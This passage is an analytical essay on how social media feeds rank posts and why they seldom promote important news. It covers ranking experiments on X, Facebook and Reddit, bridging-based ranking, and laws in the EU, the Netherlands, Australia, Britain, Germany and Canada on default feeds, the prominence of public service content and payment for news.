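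In 2020 Facebook asked people whether posts were "good for the world", and found that posts with very high reach did worse than average. This question is closer to importance than "worth your time", which concerns only the individual reader, but it still measures something different. An accurate report of a massacre is important, yet many people would hesitate to call it good for the world. According to Facebook's internal documents, the question was meant to support the demotion of unwanted posts. To find posts worth promoting, a platform could ask users how much a post's subject matters to people in their area.

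### Short tests and long-run use

Platforms have a commercial reason to care about quality, but the benefit can take months to appear. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4 percent more posts appeared on their screens. After two years, they were less active than other users. Watch time on YouTube was also down 0.5 percent three weeks after the company began demoting tabloid videos, before the rise that Goodrow reported.

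Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. But the experts named changes to quality signals as one of the main exceptions, so two-week trials are least reliable for some of the changes that reformers most want to make.

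Short tests can also understate the size of an effect. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would capture only about 28 percent of it.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose users disengage when dissatisfied and are hard to win back. In the model, the harder they are to win back, the more reason the platform may have to give up some immediate revenue to keep them satisfied.

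Promoting important stories probably would not pay off in the same way. Clickbait drives people away because they notice that it has disappointed them. Someone who never saw the report on the school buildings does not know what they missed, and may never connect a later accident with the feed. A platform could run its experiments for two years and still find no commercial reason to promote such reports.

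### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts and prioritises those that people on different sides rate as helpful. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a small non-profit platform, Sparkable, that ranks posts this way. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

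One simple version gives each post two approval scores, one for each side, and uses the lower:

bridging score = the lower of (approval among Democrats, approval among Republicans)

A post can't make up for one side's dislike with the other side's enthusiasm, as it could if the rule used an average. These posts and their scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented:

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
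|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans rebuild a playground | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Officials wrongly removed 40,000 voters from the rolls | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| State pension fund will run short in nine years | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

The playground post ranks first, though it matters least. The report on the voters ranks below it because one side dislikes it, even if every word is true, and the pension report ranks below it because it bores both sides. Bridging can therefore favour harmless posts over urgent and disputed ones, and it does not promote a dull post that nobody disputes. It would promote an evacuation notice that both parties found valuable, but ranking by average approval would promote it just as much.

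Defenders of bridging could reply that a fair post about a disputed subject can still rank well. A careful account of the voter rolls might score 4 with Democrats and 3 with Republicans, and outrank an angry one. This is a good argument for using bridging to choose among posts about the same event, but a weaker one for using it to choose between events.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Outside researchers used to need a platform's permission to test a new ranking. Now they can use a browser extension that intercepts the feed and reorders it before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used one on X in July and August 2024. *Science* published a version of the research in 2025.

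The extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The method builds on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into goals for a ranking system.

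The experiment lasted ten days, and for the first three everyone saw their normal feed. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in a trial that moved hostile posts down and 529 in one that added more. Each trial had its own control group. Hostile posts made up 10.6 percent of the average feed beforehand. The first trial cut exposure to them by 91 percent, and the second increased it by 23 percent.

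Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made their ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation. The 2.1-degree estimate has a 95 percent range from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

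Neither trial had a significant effect on visits, time spent, or the rates at which people liked and reposted what they saw. But ScienceBlog reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. A platform would probably want a larger trial before concluding that the change does not reduce engagement.

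Moving hostile posts down does little to favour important ones. The posts below them move up in the order X had already chosen, so a pension report in 60th place and a joke in 61st would both rise by about six places. The rule could also demote important posts. A furious but accurate post about a politician who had called for violence might have four of the eight features. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressing that the extension didn't remove anything, but few people scroll far enough to find a post that has dropped a long way.

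### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested five rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers chose three of the rankings through a competition and two themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the American presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who used these sites on a computer and kept the researchers' browser extension installed for at least a week.

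The table gives each ranking's effects relative to the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level. "User experience" combines questions about good and bad experiences on the three platforms.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | User experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
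| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |

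Across the five rankings combined, polarisation fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers also express the change as a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. That gap averaged about 40 degrees, and the narrowing on its own just missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, or about 11 percent, while time on Facebook fell by about 7 percent and on Reddit by about 11 percent. This suggests that X's ranking was not maximising use. The exception was Diverse Approval, the only one of the five to use the lower-score rule. It reduced time on X by half a minute a day, about 17 percent, with no detectable effect on polarisation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for that form of bridging, although the result may partly reflect errors in the language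 model's estimates of each party's approval, which nobody had systematically checked.

Two of the rankings had filters that could have kept important posts out. From mid-November, Diverse Approval added only posts of national interest, which would exclude most evacuation notices. Challenging Stereotypes rejected candidate posts that a language model rated as too niche or too pessimistic, so it could have excluded a report on an unsafe dam for being technical or for being honest about the danger. These filters were sensible for an experiment on polarisation, but they show how a feed designed to promote harmony could leave out bad news.

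The researchers could change feeds only for participants, and only on computers, whereas most people use social media on their phones. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, people who post for a living would adapt to it, so the long-run effects could be larger or quite different.

### More news without more knowledge

Add News came closest to promoting important posts. It drew on outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable, gave half the weight to moderate sources and a quarter to each side, and limited the additions to 15 percent of a person's feed. But it chose posts from these outlets by topic. For each person, the system took 50 posts from the feeds the platform had recently served, found the five news posts most similar to each, and favoured those that came up most often. Someone whose feed was full of basketball would probably get basketball news from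 reliable outlets.

This may help explain why Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The surveys showed participants five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had made false, and asked which events had happened. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and its 95 percent range excludes any gain larger than about 0.04 standard deviations. People may also have scrolled past the added posts, or heard about the main political events elsewhere.

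When the researchers combined all five rankings, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats and did not change significantly among Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance. It is still a reason to measure knowledge in future experiments, because replacing political posts can remove news as well as quarrels.

### Feeds that follow written instructions

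Language models also let users say what they want in their own words. The model estimates how well each candidate post matches the user's instruction, and the system adds that estimate to the ranking score or uses it to reorder the feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), cited earlier, takes a related approach in which users set weights on basic human values and a model ranks posts by the values they express.

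Users can ask for importance directly in a written instruction, which they can't do with a Like button. The instruction "Put anything that could endanger my family at the top, even if it's boring" covers dangers the user has never heard of. It could place a notice about contaminated tap water above a video of a skateboarding dog even if nobody had liked the notice. As with an editor's importance score, the system would still need the user's location and a way to tell whether the notice was genuine.

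The main difficulty is that few people would write such an instruction. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use the ranking controls, and some workshop participants doubted that people who won't press a button would write whole sentences. Defaults have far more influence. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72 percent did so, but when it hid them by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

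People who do write instructions may not ask for important posts. Asking for less politics would remove the voter-roll report along with the quarrels. Asking for news that "tells the truth about the other party" could reproduce the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found when they ranked tweets by stated preference. Written instructions serve users' wishes more precisely than clicks do, so they will promote important posts for people who want them and hide those posts from people who don't.

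### Testing importance itself

These field experiments measured hostility, approval, the reliability of sources or similarity to what people already saw. None used importance as its target or rated how much was at stake in a post's subject.

The extension that Stray and colleagues built could support such a test, because it can add posts as well as reorder them. Each week, several editors would independently list the most consequential events, including local ones. One group of participants would see accurate posts about those events near the top of their feeds. A second group would see the same number of posts from the same outlets, chosen at random, and a third would keep the normal feed. A few weeks later, all participants would take a quiz on the listed events. The difference in scores between the first two groups would show the effect of choosing posts by importance, separate from the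 effect of adding news.

The test would need a large sample, because even with 1,444 participants in Add News and 2,729 in the control group, researchers could reliably detect a gain in knowledge only if it was around 0.2 standard deviations or more. They should also record whether people in the first group closed the app sooner, since a platform would want to weigh any lost time on the app against the gain in knowledge.

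## Laws on the default feed and on the prominence of news

A platform that gains nothing commercially from promoting important posts will probably promote them only if a law requires it. Lawmakers have mostly avoided telling platforms how to rank posts. The European Union and Australia have focused on letting people opt out of the default ranking, while Britain and Germany require some services to make public service programmes easy to find. Canada tried to make platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking news there.

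### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It regulates recommender systems, its term for software that selects and orders what people see. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria its system uses and why some count for more than others. If the platform offers several orderings, it must let people switch between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

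Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests.

Article 38 gives people a way out of personalisation, but not necessarily out of ranking by engagement, because a feed without profiling need not be chronological. A list of the most-liked posts in France, for example, would satisfy Article 38 if everyone saw the same list. Apple's Trending Stories did not appear to be personalised in 2019, but it still leaned towards celebrities and shocking stories.

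### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological feed when the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom challenged them. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the option was not prominent, and the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Tufekci had the same problem on Facebook in 2014. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom went to court in Amsterdam and asked for an urgent ruling before the Dutch election on October 29.

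The district court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate action, so the court did not accept that users choose to undo it merely by moving to another part of the app. It also reasoned that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice when the user changed sections or reopened the app, and to make the option easy to find where it was not.

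Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. On October 28, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the order did not help the voters for whom the case had been urgent. On January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, Meta made the changes for all but around 4 percent of users, who had to wait longer.

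*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of March 10, upheld the orders and doubled the limit on the penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days. Meta had stopped contesting the breach of the DSA in this appeal, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom lost on some details. For example, the court thought Instagram users would understand that a small downward arrow meant a menu of other feeds.

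In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and the European Commission has not issued its own interpretation of what Article 27 requires of a feed's design.

The case shows that a court can make a platform remember a user's choice, and that the engineering takes months. It does not show whether the change affected what Dutch people read. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control at all. In August 2025, the Commission was looking for researchers to find out how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

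### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's plan, launched on September 8, 2026, in Albanese and Wells's statement *My feed, My Way*, requires platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users can opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow. Some accounts describe the plan as making algorithmic feeds "opt-in", which would mean that everyone starts with a feed of followed accounts and has to ask for recommendations. But the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the algorithm would not be an "opt-in" default, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that most experts would have preferred an opt-in default.

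The difference could be large because few people change a default setting, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts. A notification that everyone has to answer should lead more people to make a choice than a setting in a menu would. Much will depend on what happens to people who dismiss it, which is not specified in the September statement.

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), released in draft in September, allows the minister to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's features work for them, including what kind of content it recommends. The bill contains no clause about chronological feeds, but the feed choice is one such tool, and the minister can specify it in separate rules.

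The government revised the bill before introducing it to Parliament in October. Critics had feared political censorship, and The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reported that the revision removed the minister's power to define new kinds of harm. Parliament passed the bill on November 25. The wider duty of care, which requires online services to protect people from serious harm, takes effect in late 2027, after a 12-month transition. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

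Australian users do not have the new controls yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the government is still consulting on the rules, which will determine which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. It also points out that the description of the second option, "friends and creators they follow", specifies which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear. Unless the rules specify an order, a platform could rank those posts by predicted engagement and still comply.

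The European and Australian options therefore remove different things:

| | DSA, Article 38 | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can turn off | Profiling | Personalised recommendations in the default feed |
| What the feed could still contain | Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | Only posts from followed accounts |
| Ranking by engagement that could remain | By general popularity | By the user's predicted engagement, unless the rules forbid it |
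| Status in early December 2026 | In force; the Dutch orders stand while Meta appeals | Passed; rules on feeds still to come |

Both laws also deal with harm more broadly, and the DSA covers a wider range. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and to media freedom and pluralism. The Australian draft's lists of harmful material include threats, terrorism, pornography and the promotion of eating disorders, but not the omission of important news, such as reports that a pension system is failing.

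### If people use the feed less

The American embassy objected to the Australian draft in September, criticising "forced chronological feeds" and opt-in recommendation systems. Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, replied that Australians would now decide what they see, not someone in the United States. The embassy's criticism would be stronger against a compulsory chronological feed than against a choice that lets people keep their recommendations.

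Meta and other platforms object on more practical grounds that people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but engagement always falls when they get one. Hutchinson (2026) summarises this objection in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* and asks whether the drop in engagement is bad for anyone except the platforms.

The experiments support the platforms' factual claims, since time on Facebook fell by a fifth when Meta switched the ranking off for some users in 2020. But losing that time harms users only if they valued it. They would probably rather have spent some of it elsewhere, just as the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison would rather not have eaten the last handful of chips. Some of it may have been useful, because a ranked feed shows people things they did not know to look for. Without ranking, new creators and small publishers, who have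 few followers, would also lose a way to reach an audience.

People who use a platform less after switching to its chronological feed can still see more posts from news outlets. In the recordings from X, outlets supplied 26.7 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 in the ranked one. If someone who switched saw 80 posts instead of 100, about 21 would come from news outlets, nearly twice as many as before. Use would have to fall by 58 percent before this person saw fewer posts from outlets than in the ranked feed.

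The calculation would give a different result on TikTok, where people follow very few news outlets. A feed restricted to followed accounts also cannot show users a flood warning from a county office they don't follow, unless someone they follow reposts it. If a platform added an importance score to its recommendations, people who had opted out of them would not benefit.

ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, argues that for these reasons chronological order should not be the final goal. It prefers open alternatives that separate a social network from the system that ranks its posts. Users could then choose a ranking from a public broadcaster or a local newspaper without losing touch with friends on the network, though this would only change the feeds of those who made that choice.

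### Prominence rules for public broadcasters

Broadcasting law has long taken a more direct approach. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 led to a code that gives the main public service channels, whose duties include providing news, the top places in television programme guides. A shopping channel cannot pay to take the BBC's place, but viewers remain free to watch anything else.

As viewers moved from channels to apps, the Media Act 2024 extended the idea to smart televisions and streaming sticks, which must give "appropriate prominence" to designated services such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX. The Act does not govern what viewers see inside an app, so it does not affect YouTube's recommendations. By 2024, YouTube was the second most-watched video service in Britain, behind the BBC.

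In July 2025 Ofcom, the British media regulator, proposed that public service content, particularly news and children's programmes, should be easy to find on YouTube on fair commercial terms. It saw a strong case for legislation if necessary. Broadcasters support the idea because younger viewers increasingly watch YouTube instead of their channels. Other creators would be among those to lose out, because a row of recommendations has few places and each guaranteed place displaces someone else's video.

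The EU's directive on audiovisual media allows, but does not require, each country to ensure the appropriate prominence of services "of general interest". Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 requires television interfaces to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private services that media regulators select for their contribution to diversity. The selection criteria include how much of a service's output is political reporting or regional and local information, which is a closer measure of importance than public ownership.

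The German treaty is weaker for search engines and social feeds. It forbids the most influential ones from systematically discriminating against journalistic content without good reason, but does not require them to promote any. The European Media Freedom Act mainly protects recognised news organisations against removal. Since August 2025, a very large platform that wants to take down or restrict their content for breaking its rules must usually give them reasons and 24 hours to respond. Neither provision would help a report that ranks low because it attracts few clicks.

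Prominence rules address importance more directly than a choice of feed does, but they usually favour certain providers rather than certain subjects. In the earlier example of four invented YouTube videos, a law might add 30 points to anything from a public broadcaster. If a broadcaster made the explainer on flood risk, its score would rise from 12 to 42, above the stunt's 38.4. The evacuation notice would get no extra points because it comes from a county emergency office, so it would stay last. A broadcaster's baking show would gain the same 30 points as the explainer.

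### Who decides what deserves a place

The free-speech objection is that the state should not decide whose speech people come across first. Screen space is limited, so promoting some speakers demotes others, even if the law doesn't name them. Governments also have an interest in which speakers are promoted. A ministry that controlled the public broadcaster could use a prominence rule to put its own version of events at the top of every feed, including on a commercial platform that might be the only place where its critics had been gaining an audience.

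Defenders of the rule reply that nobody loses the right to publish and that viewers can scroll past. They add that without the rule, a private company would still decide what comes first, using criteria the public cannot vote on. A law can at least state its criteria and leave a regulator independent of ministers to apply them. This reply is convincing where the regulator and the broadcaster are independent, but much less so where the governing party appoints both.

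In 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that required cable companies to carry local television stations. The majority stressed that the law did not depend on what the stations said and that a cable company could cut stations off from viewers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), however, the court described the selection and ordering of posts in a feed as the platform's own expression. A British-style rule for YouTube would therefore be hard to defend in American courts.

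The objection is weaker when the duty is narrower. A government has very little room to favour its friends under a rule that verified evacuation orders must appear at the top of feeds in the area concerned. It has more room if the rule covers "public service content" in general, and such a rule also promotes a lot of content that hardly matters.

There is also little reason to assume that displaying news prominently makes people better informed. Regulators can enforce a channel's position in a programme guide, but viewers of a feed can move on to the next video with a swipe. The re-ranking experiment that added reliable news to feeds found no gain in what people knew. Before extending prominence rules to YouTube, a regulator could ask it to give randomly chosen viewers a guaranteed row of public service news for six months, then test whether they knew more about the period's main events than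 viewers without the row.

### Canada's news block

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations whose work they made available, including through links. It was meant to support journalism, not to change what feeds showed. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta argued that publishers post their links voluntarily and benefit from the traffic. Because the duty applied only to platforms that carried news, Meta could avoid it by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada, which it began doing in August 2023.

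A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and 43 percent across all social media. If engagement on other platforms stayed the same, meaning that readers did not make up the loss there, Meta's platforms had supplied about half of the total. The group estimated that news received about 11 million fewer views a day. Almost 30 percent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

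Only 22 percent of Canadians knew about the block, so user complaints would have been a poor measure of the loss. Many still said they got news from Facebook or Instagram, partly through screenshots of articles, which the block did not catch.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2 to 6.9 percent in the 90 days after the block began. The mix of sources people engaged with became less reliable, but people did not necessarily see more falsehoods. If engagement with reliable sources fell by 70 percent and engagement with unreliable ones did not change, the share would rise to about 7 percent.

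Two weeks after the block began, wildfires forced about 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife, in the Northwest Territories, and thousands more to leave the area around Kelowna, in British Columbia. Local outlets could not share their reports on Facebook, so residents shared screenshots instead. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety. Meta replied that government agencies and emergency services could still post, and that people were using its tool for telling friends they were safe.

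Both statements can be true. An official evacuation order could still appear, but a reporter's account of which petrol stations along the road had run dry could not. Almost all of Yellowknife's residents got out within days, which suggests that the order reached them somehow. Their evacuation doesn't show whether anyone left later, or took a worse route, because they lacked local news. Finding that out would have required surveying evacuees about what they had seen and when.

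Outside estimates of Facebook use in Canada showed no clear fall after Meta blocked news. This undermined the law's main assumption, that platforms needed news enough to pay for it. It also helps explain why a platform that ranks posts for visits and engagement has so little reason to promote news, since Meta seems to have lost few visits by removing nearly all of it. The block's effect on publishers is much better established than its effect on what Canadians know. Meta was also reducing political content elsewhere in the same years, so not every later change in Canadians' feeds was due to the block.

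By August 2025 Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, had indicated that the government was considering repeal. Facebook had blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 over a similar law, and for a time the block also affected the pages of health departments and emergency services. Australia has since designed a "news bargaining incentive", which UTS (2026) lists among the government's moves on media regulation in the third quarter of this year. As announced in December 2024, it is a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, with reductions for those that make deals with publishers. This removes the financial reason to block news but doesn't oblige platforms to show it, so a platform could pay publishers in full and still rank their reports so low that few people would see them.
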